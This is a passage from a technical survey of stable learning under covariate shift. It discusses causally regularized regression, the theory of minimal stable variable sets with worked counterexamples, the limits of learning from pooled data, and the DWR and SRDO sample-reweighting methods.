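Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, describe Causally Regularized Logistic Regression (CRLR), which has the same objective as GBR. They applied it to images as well as to the WeChat data. For images, each covariate was a "visual word", a recurring local pattern found by a conventional feature detector.

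They took ten categories from YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million images, with five contexts for each category. Dogs, for instance, appeared on grass, on a beach, in a car, in the sea and in snow. They trained on three contexts, which made up 66%, 17% and 17% of the training images, validated on a fourth and tested on the fifth. They also used Office-Caltech, a set of images from four sources, training on one source and testing on another in all twelve combinations.

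| Test accuracy | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with lasso penalty | CRLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.565 | 0.576 | 0.727 |
| Cat | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.669 |
| Tree | 0.732 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Bridge | 0.644 | 0.630 | 0.617 |
| Mean of the ten YFCC100M categories | 0.656 | 0.637 | 0.697 |
| Mean of the twelve Office-Caltech pairs | 0.810 | 0.888 | 0.895 |

CRLR was more accurate than every other method tested, including a support vector machine and a small neural network, in nine of the ten YFCC100M categories. The gain was largest for dogs, the category whose training and test images differed most. Shen and colleagues also marked the five most influential visual words in example pictures. Most of CRLR's were on the object, such as a dog's nose or fur, while many of those from ordinary logistic regression were on the background. In some pictures of trains, CRLR also relied on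 the background.

They attribute the improvement over logistic regression to balancing, but CRLR, unlike plain logistic regression, also penalises the size of its coefficients. On YFCC100M, the lasso penalty alone lowered the average accuracy, which supports their explanation. On Office-Caltech, the penalty alone accounts for 7.8 of the 8.5 percentage points by which CRLR beat plain logistic regression. The evidence for balancing therefore comes mainly from YFCC100M, where the researchers had deliberately made the contexts differ.

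### Whether the coefficients are causal effects

Shen and colleagues make the strongest causal claim in this literature. They define causal variables as the direct causes of the outcome in a causal graph and write that CRLR's coefficients "can imply causation". Kuang and colleagues are more cautious. They call the stable covariates "causal" but add that "structural" would sometimes describe them better.

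Both papers assume no unobserved confounders. In a study of one treatment, if this assumption and overlap both hold, the difference in outcomes between the balanced groups can be interpreted as a causal effect. Weighting cannot test the assumption because the weights are computed only from the recorded covariates.

Suppose that income, which the WeChat data might not record, influences both which phone people own and whether they like a handbag advertisement. Half of all users have high incomes. Of these, 90% own an expensive phone and 90% like the advertisement, compared with 10% for each among other users, and there is no other link between the two. Then 82% of the owners of expensive phones like the advertisement, compared with 18% of other users. Balancing the other covariates does not remove this difference unless they reveal income, even though giving someone an expensive phone would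 not change whether they like the advertisement. Predictions based on phone ownership could also be less accurate in another city, where the link between phones and income may be weaker.

A covariate can also be a consequence of the outcome. A symptom may predict a disease very well, but suppressing the symptom would not cure the patient. If the symptom occurs in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, and half of the population is ill, then 90% of people with the symptom have the disease. In a population where only 10% are ill, 50% of people with the symptom have the disease. A logistic regression would give the symptom the same large coefficient in both populations, but that coefficient is not a causal effect. A model trained on the first population would also predict probabilities that are too high for the second.

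Treating every covariate as a treatment creates a further problem that a study of one treatment avoids. Rosenbaum and Rubin require that all covariates precede the treatment. If one covariate affects another, this requirement fails when the first is the treatment, because the second comes after it. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and both the drug and blood pressure are covariates. Weights that make them independent leave the drug with a coefficient of zero, even though taking it prevents strokes. This is harmless for prediction, since blood pressure already contains the information the drug would provide, but badly misleading for deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

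Even when every covariate precedes the outcome and none affects another, the coefficient is an average effect over an artificial population in which the covariates are independent. If the effect is positive for some people and negative for others, that average can be zero.

Using the weights for prediction assumes less than using them for causal inference, because it relies on the stability assumption and doesn't require interpreting the coefficients as causal. Later theoretical work therefore focuses on the minimal stable variable set.

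Machine learning researchers usually look to causal inference for help with interventions and decisions. Advocates of stable learning argue that ideas from causal inference can also improve prediction where users care about stability, explanation or fairness. *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, presented stable learning as a way to connect the two fields and make learning algorithms more stable and easier to interpret.

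The experiments with DGBR and CRLR support the stability part of this argument, in the environments the researchers constructed. They provide little evidence about causes, because the researchers did not change a covariate and observe what happened to the outcome. An advertiser could use such a model to predict which users will like an advertisement, but would need an experiment to learn whether changing a user's settings would make any difference.

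## Conditions under which decorrelation finds the stable variables

The 2018 theorem on global balancing shows that suitable weights exist, but not which covariates a regression with those weights will use. Xu and colleagues answered this by treating the weighted regression as a way of selecting covariates, where a covariate is selected if its coefficient is not zero. Their results depend on four conditions.

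- **Covariate shift.** Only the distribution of the covariates changes between training and test, and the same combinations of values can occur in both.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of covariate values has positive probability in training.
- **Exact weights.** The weights are positive, depend only on the covariates and make them mutually independent, each with mean zero.
- **Unlimited data.** The regression uses the true distribution and not a sample from it.

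A finite-sample bound relaxes the last two conditions, which concern the procedure. The first two concern the world, and nothing in the theory relaxes the first.

### The set the theory looks for

A set of covariates S is a stable variable set if E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]. It is minimal if dropping any covariate breaks this equality.

Xu and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift and positivity, a set of covariates is enough for the best possible prediction on the test distribution if and only if it is a stable variable set in training. The result covers squared error and, for binary outcomes, cross-entropy (the loss that logistic regression minimises), because predicting the expected outcome minimises both.

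There is provably only one minimal stable variable set, and every other stable variable set contains it. Three covariates, A, B and C, are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose that A and B together determine the expected outcome, and that B and C together also determine it. Then changing A while holding B and C fixed does not change the expected outcome, so it does not depend on A. By the same reasoning it does not depend on C, so B alone determines it.

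The argument needs positivity because it varies A while holding C fixed, which would be impossible if A and C were always identical in training. Each might then be a minimal stable variable set by itself, and there would be no basis in the data for choosing between them.

An older concept, the Markov boundary, is the smallest set of covariates that makes the outcome independent of all the rest. It concerns the whole distribution of the outcome, whereas the minimal stable variable set concerns only its mean. The minimal stable variable set is therefore always contained in the Markov boundary, and it can be smaller. Xu and colleagues take their example from Strobl and Visweswaran (2015), in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models*:

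$$Y = f(X_1) + \text{noise with standard deviation } g(X_2).$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when X₂ is 0 and 3 when X₂ is 1. The expected outcome is f(X₁) in both cases, so X₂ doesn't help minimise squared error and lies outside the minimal stable variable set. X₂ still belongs to the Markov boundary. It is needed for a 95% prediction interval, which is about ±2 when X₂ is 0 and about ±6 when X₂ is 1.

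For a binary outcome the two sets coincide, since the probability of one class fixes the whole distribution.

### Why an unstable variable gets a coefficient of zero

Let V be a covariate outside the minimal stable variable set, let Z stand for all the other covariates, and let the subscript w mark the weighted distribution. The proof takes three lines:

$$E_w[Y \mid V, Z] = E[Y \mid V, Z] = f(Z),$$

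$$\mathrm{Cov}_w(V, Y) = E_w[V f(Z)] - E_w[V]\,E_w[f(Z)] = 0,$$

$$\beta_V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w(V,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}_w(V)} = 0.$$

The first line holds because weights that depend only on the covariates leave the distribution of Y given the covariates unchanged. The second holds because V and Z are independent in the weighted distribution. The third holds because V is uncorrelated with every other covariate in that distribution, so its coefficient is the same as in a regression on V alone.

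The function f can have any shape, so a linear regression gives V a coefficient of zero even when it badly misrepresents the relation between Y and the stable variables. However, the second line requires independence, not just zero covariances.

It matters that the means are zero because the regression in the theory has no intercept. If the outcome always equals 1 and V is 0 or 1 equally often, a regression through the origin gives V a coefficient of 1, although V is irrelevant. Weighting by the density ratio does not change the mean of each covariate, so the analyst should subtract the means first or include an intercept.

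The result does not require full independence. Strobl and Visweswaran prove a related theorem for linear models fitted without sample weights under any convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss. Suppose that, given S, the outcome is independent of the remaining covariates and the expected value of those covariates is a linear function of S. Then the best-fitting linear model, if it is unique, has zero coefficients on all covariates outside S, no matter how nonlinear the true relation is.

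Jointly normal covariates always meet this requirement. The unstable variables then get zero coefficients in large samples, even without reweighting and even if the model is wrong. The worked example does not meet the requirement because the expected value of V given S₁ and S₂ is 0.8·S₁S₂, which is not linear. Independence weights fix this by making that expected value constant. The same theorem, applied to the weighted data, extends the zero-coefficient result from least squares to logistic regression.

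### A stable variable can get zero too

Xu and colleagues prove a partial converse, that each covariate in the minimal stable variable set has a non-zero coefficient under at least one independence weighting. Other independence weightings may still give that covariate a coefficient of zero.

Let Y = S², where S can be −2, −1, 1 or 2. If the four values have equal weighted probability, the covariance between S and S² is zero, and so is the coefficient on S. Now let the weighted probabilities be 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The mean of S is still zero, but the distribution is no longer symmetric, and the coefficient is E[S³]/E[S²] = 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. Both weightings satisfy the definition, but the regression detects S only under the second.

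Even the weaker converse fails as Xu and colleagues state it. Let Y = S₁S₂, where both covariates are +1 or −1 and all four combinations occur. Both belong to the minimal stable variable set, since neither alone says anything about the product. A covariate with these two values has mean zero only if it splits evenly, so there is just one weighted distribution with independent covariates and zero means, the one in which each combination has probability 0.25. Under it the coefficient on S₁ is

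$$E_w[S_1 \cdot S_1S_2] = E_w[S_1^2]\,E_w[S_2] = 1 \times 0 = 0,$$

and the coefficient on S₂ vanishes in the same way. No suitable weighting exists for either covariate. The calculation does not depend on the values ±1, because a pure product of two independent covariates with mean zero is uncorrelated with both of them whatever values they take.

The theorem requires the covariates to have zero means, but the proof in the appendix never imposes this condition. It constructs a distribution in which the covariates are independent and have the same range of values as in training. It also computes the coefficient as a covariance divided by a variance, which is the formula for a regression with an intercept. For example, if S₂ equals +1 with weighted probability 0.75, its mean is 0.5, and the coefficient on S₁ is 0.5 in a regression with an intercept. The converse therefore holds if one drops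 the requirement of zero means and adds an intercept.

Xu and colleagues describe failures to detect a stable variable as very rare. Simulations by Strobl and Visweswaran suggest they can be common when covariates are symmetric around zero. The outcome was X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + X₄⁴ + X₅⁵, with random coefficients on the terms, and the five covariates were independent. Their linear method found an average of 2.11 of the five when the covariates were normally distributed. If those distributions had mean zero, as the description implies, X₂² and X₄⁴ were uncorrelated with X₂ and X₄, so a linear method could find at most three of the covariates.

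With covariates from a symmetric distribution between 0 and 1, where an even power rises steadily with its covariate, the average was 4.47.

A zero coefficient is thus weak evidence that a covariate is irrelevant. In the worked example, S₁ and S₂ kept coefficients of 1 because each had a separate linear effect. If the outcome had been S₁S₂ alone, the weighted regression would have predicted zero for everyone. Its error would have been the same in every environment, but it would have had no predictive value unless the product S₁S₂ was added as a covariate.

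### Finite samples and estimated weights

A further theorem bounds the error when the sample is finite and the weights are estimates. Let β_w be the coefficients under the exact weights with unlimited data, and β̂ the coefficients the analyst obtains. With probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ᵗ,

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta_w\|^2 \le \frac{4\delta\sigma^2(d+2\sqrt{td}+2t)}{nD} + \frac{8\delta B^2C^2(1+\epsilon)(1+\sqrt{8t})^2}{nD^2} + \frac{4\epsilon^2M}{D^2} + o(1/n),$$

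$$D = \Lambda - \epsilon\sqrt{E\|X\|^4}.$$

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of covariates, and t sets the confidence level.

- The first term comes from noise in the outcome, whose size is σ. It grows with the number of covariates and with δ, an upper limit on the estimated weights.
- The second term comes from misspecification. C is the largest gap between the true expected outcome and the linear model's prediction, and B is the greatest length of a covariate vector. This term remains even if the outcome has no noise, because a wrong model fits each random sample a little differently.
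- The third term comes from errors in the weights. ε is their root mean squared error, and M is a constant for a given problem. There is no n in this term, so collecting more data helps only if it also improves the weights.
- D appears in every denominator. Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix, which is close to zero when some covariates remain nearly collinear after weighting. Errors in the weights reduce D further, and the bound applies only while D is positive.
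- The last part, o(1/n), stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

If both 1/n and ε go to zero, the coefficients on the unstable variables also go to zero. With a finite sample, though, the bound can be much larger than the actual error. In the worked example, Λ is 1, B² is 3, C is 1, the largest weight is 5 and the outcome has no noise. With 1,000 examples, exact weights and t = 4 (about 95% confidence), the second term of the bound alone is 5.3, while the actual squared error of the three coefficients together would average about 0.008.

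The bound also allows very little error in the weights. For this example D is 1 − 3ε, so ε must stay below one third. If an analyst estimated the weight of the rare cells as 4 instead of 5, and that of the common cells as 0.667 instead of 0.556, ε would be exactly one third and the bound would guarantee nothing. Yet reweighting would still reduce the coefficient on V to 0.2, a quarter of its unweighted value. The theorem identifies what drives the error, but its bound is too loose for choosing a sample size.

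The third term also differs between methods. DWR removes only linear correlations, so its weights can stay far from the exact ones no matter how many examples it has. In the worked example, equal weights already satisfy DWR's target but have an ε of 1.33. Xu and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and in their simulations DWR performed worse than a density-ratio method when the outcome depended on the covariates in a complex way.

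*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* gives a theorem with a milder requirement. If the correlations between stable and unstable variables are weak enough, the lasso selects exactly the stable variables with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. Imperfect weights could then suffice if the analyst adds a penalty on the coefficients.

The theorem also assumes that the non-linear term missing from the model is uncorrelated with "the linear part", which must include the unstable variables for the result to hold. In the worked example, V is uncorrelated with both stable variables, but the lasso keeps V because it is correlated with the missing product. The weights still have to remove that correlation.

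### When the outcome influences a covariate

So far V has had no bearing on the outcome once the stable variables are known. This no longer holds if the outcome affects V. Suppose the outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. In training, S agrees with Y in 75% of cases and V agrees with Y in 90%, independently of each other once Y is fixed. S's rate of agreement is the same everywhere, but V's can change outside training.

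| S | V | Training probability | Weight | Expected Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.714 | 0.929 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.15 | 1.667 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.15 | 1.667 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.35 | 0.714 | −0.929 |

The weights make S and V exactly independent. For the unweighted regression, the average of SY is 0.5, that of VY is 0.8 and that of SV is 0.4, which gives

$$\beta_S = \frac{0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.4^2} \approx 0.21, \qquad \beta_V = \frac{0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.4^2} \approx 0.71.$$

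For the weighted regression, averaging S and V times the expected outcome over four equally likely cells gives

$$\beta_S = \frac{0.929 - 0.5}{2} \approx 0.21, \qquad \beta_V = \frac{0.929 + 0.5}{2} \approx 0.71.$$

The expected outcome in the table is exactly 0.214S + 0.714V, so the linear model is already correct and reweighting does not change its coefficients. Because the expected outcome depends on V, V belongs to the minimal stable variable set of the training distribution. Selecting V is therefore consistent with the theory, even though V will cause problems. Reweighting only reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 840.

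In an environment where V agrees with Y only 10% of the time, the expected value of Y when S = V = +1 falls from 0.93 to −0.5. The relation between Y and the covariates has changed, so this is not covariate shift. The model's prediction always has the same sign as V, so its accuracy drops from 90% to 10%. A model that used only S would be right 75% of the time in both environments.

The founding papers do not cover this case. In 2018, Kuang and colleagues allowed three diagrams, in which S and V are unrelated, S causes V, or V causes S. None has an arrow from the outcome to V. By contrast, Strobl and Visweswaran note that the Markov boundary in a causal graph contains the outcome's direct effects, the other direct causes of those effects, and the direct causes of the outcome itself.

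Coloured MNIST, a well-known benchmark of handwritten digits in red or green, has the same structure. As *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the shape of the digit agrees with the label in 75% of cases. The colour depends on the label and agrees with it in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test time. A network trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data was 86.4% accurate in training and 14.5% accurate at test time, while one given only the shape was 72.1% accurate at test time. Weights that made shape and colour independent would leave the regression coefficients unchanged, for the same reason as in the table.

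### Hidden confounders, missing combinations and several classes

An unrecorded variable that influences both V and the outcome has the same effect as an arrow from the outcome to V. Kuang and colleagues write the outcome as a function of the stable variables S plus an error term, and they require the error to be independent of V given S. If a hidden confounder links V to the error, V helps predict the outcome at every level of S, and no weighting based on the recorded covariates removes this dependence.

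Hidden confounders harm prediction only when their relation to the covariates changes. In the earlier example of phones and a handbag advertisement, 82% of people with expensive phones like the advertisement. That share would fall to 50% in a city where half the people still have high incomes but owning an expensive phone is unrelated to income. If the link between phones and income were the same in every city, phone ownership would be a reliable predictor.

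Missing combinations of covariate values cause a different kind of failure, because reweighting cannot add examples that are not in the data. Kuang and colleagues calculated the imbalance that can remain when some combinations are missing and the rest are weighted to be equally common. If one of the eight combinations of three binary covariates is missing, the share of examples in which one covariate is 1 can differ by 1/6 between examples where a second covariate is 1 and those where it is 0. If four are missing, the difference can be 1, which happens when two covariates always have the same value.

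Continuous covariates can have a unique Markov boundary and still be impossible to decorrelate. Strobl and Visweswaran point out that the boundary is unique even without full positivity if the density is continuous and steps that change one covariate at a time connect all the possible combinations of values. The heights and weights of adults may well satisfy this. But if height and weight were independent, some two-metre adults would weigh 40 kilograms, and reweighting a sample of real people can't produce such adults. An analyst has to accept partial independence or use covariates with fewer impossible combinations.

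Strobl and Visweswaran regard positivity as a reasonable assumption whenever the data contain some uncertainty, and Xu and colleagues follow them. Noise makes more combinations of covariate values possible in principle, but not frequent enough to appear in a sample of realistic size.

The theory also does not cover outcomes with more than two classes. The expected value of a label that can be "dog", "cat" or "horse" has no meaning, and numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 would place a cat halfway between a dog and a horse. Xu and colleagues leave this case to future work.

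Part of the theory extends to classification if one replaces the label with a separate yes-or-no outcome for each class. The zero-coefficient proof then applies to a weighted least-squares regression for each outcome, and the covariates to keep are those that matter for at least one class. This setting still differs from a deep network, where the features change during training.

The minimal stable variable set can also be too small for losses other than squared error. The mean is the best prediction under squared error, but the median is best under absolute error. An analyst who minimises absolute error therefore needs a covariate that shifts the median, even if it does not change the mean and so lies outside the set.

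### Labels that can be read from the image

A defender of stable learning can reply that S is a poor guide to the outcome in the example with the outcome and V. In many image tasks, the object determines the label. The label may well have influenced the background, since people choose where to photograph their dogs, but once the animal is visible, the background adds no information about the label.

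If S agrees with Y in every case, the coefficients become 1 on S and 0 on V, even though V still depends on Y and agrees with it 90% of the time. If S agrees with Y in 99% of cases, they are 0.92 and 0.08. The outcome's influence on V therefore does little harm when the stable variables predict the outcome almost perfectly, which makes covariate shift a plausible assumption for photographs of common objects.

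The reply is weaker when the image doesn't fully determine the label. For example, a doctor may confirm a diagnosis with a later test, and a scan may show only some of the signs. Labelling errors and partly hidden objects also weaken the reply. Coloured MNIST has label noise by design, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time.

With a deep network, covariate shift may hold for the images but fail for the learned features that the method reweights, because an image can determine the label even when those features do not. For example, if the network has no good feature for a dog's muzzle, the feature for water still carries information about the label, given all the other features.

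### Why a correct model needs no weights

In the worked example, a regression that included the missing product needed no weights. The same is true of any correct linear model in a large sample. Suppose the expected outcome is exactly βᵀX. For any weights w(X) that depend only on the covariates,

$$E[w(X)\,X\,Y] = E[w(X)\,XX^{\top}]\,\beta.$$

Weighted least squares multiplies the left side by the inverse of the matrix on the right, so it returns β for any weights that leave that matrix invertible. Ordinary least squares, which weights all samples equally, therefore also gives every unstable variable a coefficient of zero. The same holds for any model flexible enough to reproduce the expected outcome, if the sample is large enough to determine it.

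Kuang and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced global balancing. Under their assumptions, estimating the expected outcome accurately is enough to solve the problem. They write that ordinary least squares can give an accurate estimate when there are a few discrete features and enough data, and that penalised regression can when there are many features but only a few matter.

The argument for an alternative to the lasso applies when many features matter and the data are limited. The lasso then leaves out some relevant covariates, and the coefficients on the others absorb part of the missing effects. How much these coefficients absorb depends on the correlations in the training environment, so predictions become inaccurate when those correlations change.

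The theory's strongest result assumes unlimited data and exact weights. With unlimited data, an analyst could estimate the expected outcome with a flexible model and see which covariates it depends on, without computing weights. The result is informative for an analyst who insists on a linear model, perhaps because it is easy to explain or because the sample is too small to fit a more flexible one. In the second case, however, the sample may also be too small to estimate good weights, since estimating a joint density in many dimensions is also hard.

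The case for reweighting therefore depends on the empirical claim that approximate weights are easier to learn than an accurate model of the outcome. This could well be true when the covariates have a simple joint distribution and the outcome depends on them in a complicated way, but it is less likely in the opposite case. A separate difficulty is that networks with more parameters than training examples can fit every example whatever its weight.

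### What pooled data cannot show

Training data can look normal both in the example where the outcome causes V and under ordinary covariate shift. Lin and colleagues show that no method could distinguish such cases using only the pooled data. They construct two accounts of how a binary outcome and two binary features arise, each with two training environments of equal size.

| | First account | Second account |
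|---|---|---|
| Cause of the outcome | X₁, which agrees with Y in 75% of cases | X₂, which agrees with Y in 85% of cases |
| Consequence of the outcome | X₂, which agrees with Y in 80% and 90% of cases in the two environments | X₁, which agrees with Y in 80% and 70% of cases in the two environments |
| Feature to rely on elsewhere | X₁ | X₂ |

Under both accounts, X₁ agrees with the outcome in 75% of the pooled cases and X₂ in 85%, and the two features are independent given the outcome. The joint distributions are identical, so any method that uses only the pooled data must return the same model for both accounts. If that model relies on X₂, it will fail in new environments under the first account.

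This also applies to reweighting, whose weights depend on the pooled distribution of X₁ and X₂. With the values coded as +1 and −1, the coefficients are 0.29 and 0.60 with or without weights.

Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled distribution in which a spurious feature is related to the outcome, a different process can generate the same distribution with different invariant features. By invariant features, they mean direct causes of the outcome.

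Several methods were tested on Coloured MNIST and on a variant in which colour causes the label and shape is spurious. In both datasets, the spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of test cases.

| Test accuracy | Shape is the cause | Colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers environments from the errors of a first model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
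| Invariant risk minimisation, given the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL appears to solve the problem on the first dataset because it assumes that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one, which happens to be true there. This assumption is false on the second dataset, and only the method with environment labels did well on both.

This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem of Xu and colleagues, because the minimal stable variable set of the pooled distribution is unique and contains both X₁ and X₂. But the data cannot establish the premise that the outcome will keep the same relation to that set in future. Under either account the premise is false, because the relation already differs between the two training environments and pooling hides the difference.

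Covariate shift is thus an assumption about environments the analyst has not seen, and it has to be justified by knowledge of how the data arose. The assumption is easy to defend for photographs that someone labelled by looking at them. In medical records, a symptom, treatment or billing code may be a consequence of the diagnosis, so the analyst would have to check each covariate and drop those that the outcome could have influenced.

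Lin and colleagues propose using an extra variable, such as the time or place of each observation, to infer environments. The relation between the invariant features and the outcome must not change with this variable. For each spurious feature, there must be some way to divide the data by the variable so that the feature's relation to the outcome changes between the groups. They prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for their method.

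An experiment on house prices used the year of construction as the extra variable, with houses built up to 1950 for training and later ones for testing. The average squared error on the later houses was 0.334, compared with 0.476 for ordinary training.

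## Learning weights for regression on tabular data

The zero-coefficient result assumes exact weights, but an analyst with real data has to estimate them. Two methods from the 2020 AAAI conference do this for linear models. DWR searches directly for weights that bring the covariances between covariates close to zero. The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO) trains a classifier and computes the weights from its output.

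### How correlation magnifies a small error

Shen and colleagues, who developed SRDO, start from an outcome that is almost linear in the covariates:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta^{\top}X+b(X)+\varepsilon,\qquad |b(X)|\le\delta.$$

A linear model leaves out the term b(X). They assume that the linear part is the same in every environment but that b(X) may change, so they aim to estimate β as accurately as possible.

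With unlimited data, the error in the least-squares slopes is

$$\hat\beta-\beta=\Sigma^{-1}E\big[(X-E[X])\,b(X)\big],$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates. The length of this error vector is at most δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. That eigenvalue is the variance of the data in the direction in which they vary least. A slope is a covariance divided by a variance. In this direction, the covariance with b(X) can be as large as δγ and the variance is γ², so the slope can be wrong by δ/γ.

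Two standardised covariates with a correlation of 0.9 have a variance of 1.9 along their sum and 0.1 along their difference. Hence γ² = 0.1, and the slopes can be off by up to about 3.2δ. This limit is 10δ at a correlation of 0.99 and δ for uncorrelated covariates.

This kind of error is hard to notice in training because the two covariates seldom differ by much. At a training correlation of 0.9, the wrong slopes add a prediction error of typical size δ in the worst case. If the correlation is −0.9 in a new environment, the variance along the difference direction rises from 0.1 to 1.9, and the same slopes add an error of about 4.4δ.

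Weights that make the covariates uncorrelated, with variances still equal to one, raise γ to 1. To show that approximate success is enough, Shen and colleagues use a standard bound on eigenvalues. If no weighted correlation among p standardised covariates exceeds ξ in size, then

$$\gamma^2\ge 1-(p-1)\,\xi.$$

With ten covariates and correlations of at most 0.05, γ² is at least 0.55 and the slope error is at most about 1.35δ.

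Removing correlation therefore stops the error from being magnified, but the original error remains. In the eight-cell example, γ was 1 from the start, and the coefficient on V was still wrong by 0.8.

### DWR: solving for zero covariances

Two bounded covariates are independent if the mean of $X_j^aX_k^b$ equals the mean of $X_j^a$ times the mean of $X_k^b$ for all positive whole numbers a and b. Kuang and colleagues note that no finite sample can satisfy infinitely many such equations, and in DWR they keep only the one with a = b = 1. It says that the weighted covariance is zero:

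$$C_{jk}(W)=\frac1n\sum_i W_iX_{ij}X_{ik}-\Big(\frac1n\sum_i W_iX_{ij}\Big)\Big(\frac1n\sum_i W_iX_{ik}\Big)=0.$$

DWR chooses the weights W and the coefficients β together by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,(Y_i-X_i\beta)^2$$

subject to five constraints:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k\ne j}C_{jk}(W)^2<\lambda_2,\qquad \sum_j|\beta_j|<\lambda_1,\qquad \frac1n\sum_i W_i^2<\lambda_3,$$

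$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i W_i-1\Big)^2<\lambda_4,\qquad W_i\ge0.$$

The λ₂ constraint limits the remaining covariances. The other three constraints serve the same purposes as the penalties in GBR: λ₁ limits the size of the coefficients, λ₃ limits the spread of the weights, and λ₄ limits how far the average weight can be from one.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set every weight to one and every coefficient to zero.
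2. Hold β fixed and update W by gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest.
3. Hold W fixed and update β in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops changing or the iterations run out.

In practice the limits seem to act as penalties added to the objective. Kuang and colleagues report that prediction error fell as λ₂ rose to 10, then increased slightly. A higher limit would permit more correlation, so the pattern makes more sense if λ₂ multiplies the covariance term.

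The gradient of that term shows which rows gain weight. If the weighted means are zero, its derivative with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W_i}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\ne j}C_{jk}^2=\frac2n\sum_{j}\sum_{k\ne j}C_{jk}\,X_{ij}X_{ik}.$$

Suppose floor area and number of bedrooms are positively correlated in a table of houses. To decorrelate them, the method lowers the weights of large houses with many bedrooms and small houses with few, and raises the weights of large houses with few bedrooms and small houses with many. The prediction error also contributes to the gradient, lowering the weights of rows that the current model predicts badly. At first, these are the rows with the largest squared outcomes, because β starts at zero.

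Many sets of weights can satisfy the covariance equations. With ten covariates and 2,000 rows, there are 45 equations and 2,000 weights to choose. Yu and colleagues prove that if the weighted means must also be zero and the equations have a solution, they have infinitely many once n exceeds p(p+1)/2 + 1, which is 56 for ten covariates. Kuang and colleagues prove that their penalty on the mean squared weight makes the solution unique when n is large and the penalties are suitably scaled. Without such a penalty, the starting values influence which solution the algorithm reaches.

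Later papers use the name DWR for a simpler procedure. Xu and colleagues first learn the weights by minimising the squared covariances plus the penalties on the sum and spread of the weights, and then run weighted least squares. The first step does not use the outcomes, so the algorithm cannot discard rows for fitting the current model poorly.

Kuang and colleagues varied the number of covariates in their simulation while keeping 2,000 training examples. They selected examples according to how closely an unstable covariate matched the noise-free part of the outcome, so the simulation satisfies covariate shift. The coefficient error below is the sum of the absolute values of the unstable covariates' coefficients, which should all be zero.

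| Covariates | Distinct covariances | Coefficient error, least squares | Coefficient error, DWR | Stability error, least squares | Stability error, DWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.243 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.426 | 0.260 | 0.116 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 780 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.138 | 0.073 |

DWR reduced the coefficient error by 79% with ten covariates but by only 8% with forty. This is consistent with *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, which warns that the covariance loss is hard to bring near zero unless the sample is much larger than the number of covariates. Even with forty covariates, DWR roughly halved the stability error, possibly because only four of the twenty unstable covariates changed their relation to the stable ones between environments, so errors on the other sixteen mattered less for stability.

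### SRDO: telling real rows from shuffled rows

SRDO estimates the density ratio for independence without estimating either density. The analyst builds an artificial table in which the covariates are independent and trains a classifier to distinguish it from the real one. The steps are:

1. For each row of the artificial table, draw the value of every covariate at random from that covariate's column in the real table, separately for each column.
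2. Label the artificial rows Z = 1 and the real rows Z = 0.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a row with covariates x is artificial.
4. Give each real row the weight P(Z = 1 | x)/P(Z = 0 | x), which is the classifier's odds that the row is artificial.
5. Divide all the weights by their average, so that they average one.
6. Fit the regression to the real rows with these weights.

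The shuffled table keeps the separate distribution of every covariate but breaks the links between them. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid x)}{P(Z=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(Z=1)}{P(Z=0)}\cdot\frac{P_{shuffled}(x)}{P_{train}(x)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every row and equals one if the two tables have the same length. The second is the density ratio.

A small house with six bedrooms is rare in a real table but more common after shuffling. If the classifier gives such a house an 80% chance of being artificial, its weight before rescaling is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A house with a typical combination of size and number of bedrooms might have a 30% chance and a weight of about 0.43.

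The weights depend heavily on the choice of classifier. A logistic regression on the original columns would give every row even odds, and therefore a weight of one, because each column has the same distribution in both tables. A logistic regression that also includes products of two covariates can detect correlations, but it would miss the three-way dependence in the eight-cell example.

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues followed the official SRDO code and used a neural network with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, which has 651 parameters when there are ten covariates. They also restricted the weights to a range such as 1/10 to 10, which prevents a few extreme odds from dominating the regression.

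A flexible classifier can also memorise the real rows. It will then assign each of them a low probability of being artificial, and the differences between their odds will partly reflect memorisation. The random shuffle also adds error, because a different shuffle gives somewhat different weights. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* calls the resampling a rough process that makes the density ratio less accurate.

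Classification is one of several ways to estimate the ratio. Xu and colleagues also describe least-squares importance fitting, which learns a weight function w directly by minimising

$$L(w)=\tfrac12E_{train}[w(X)^2]-E_{shuffled}[w(X)].$$

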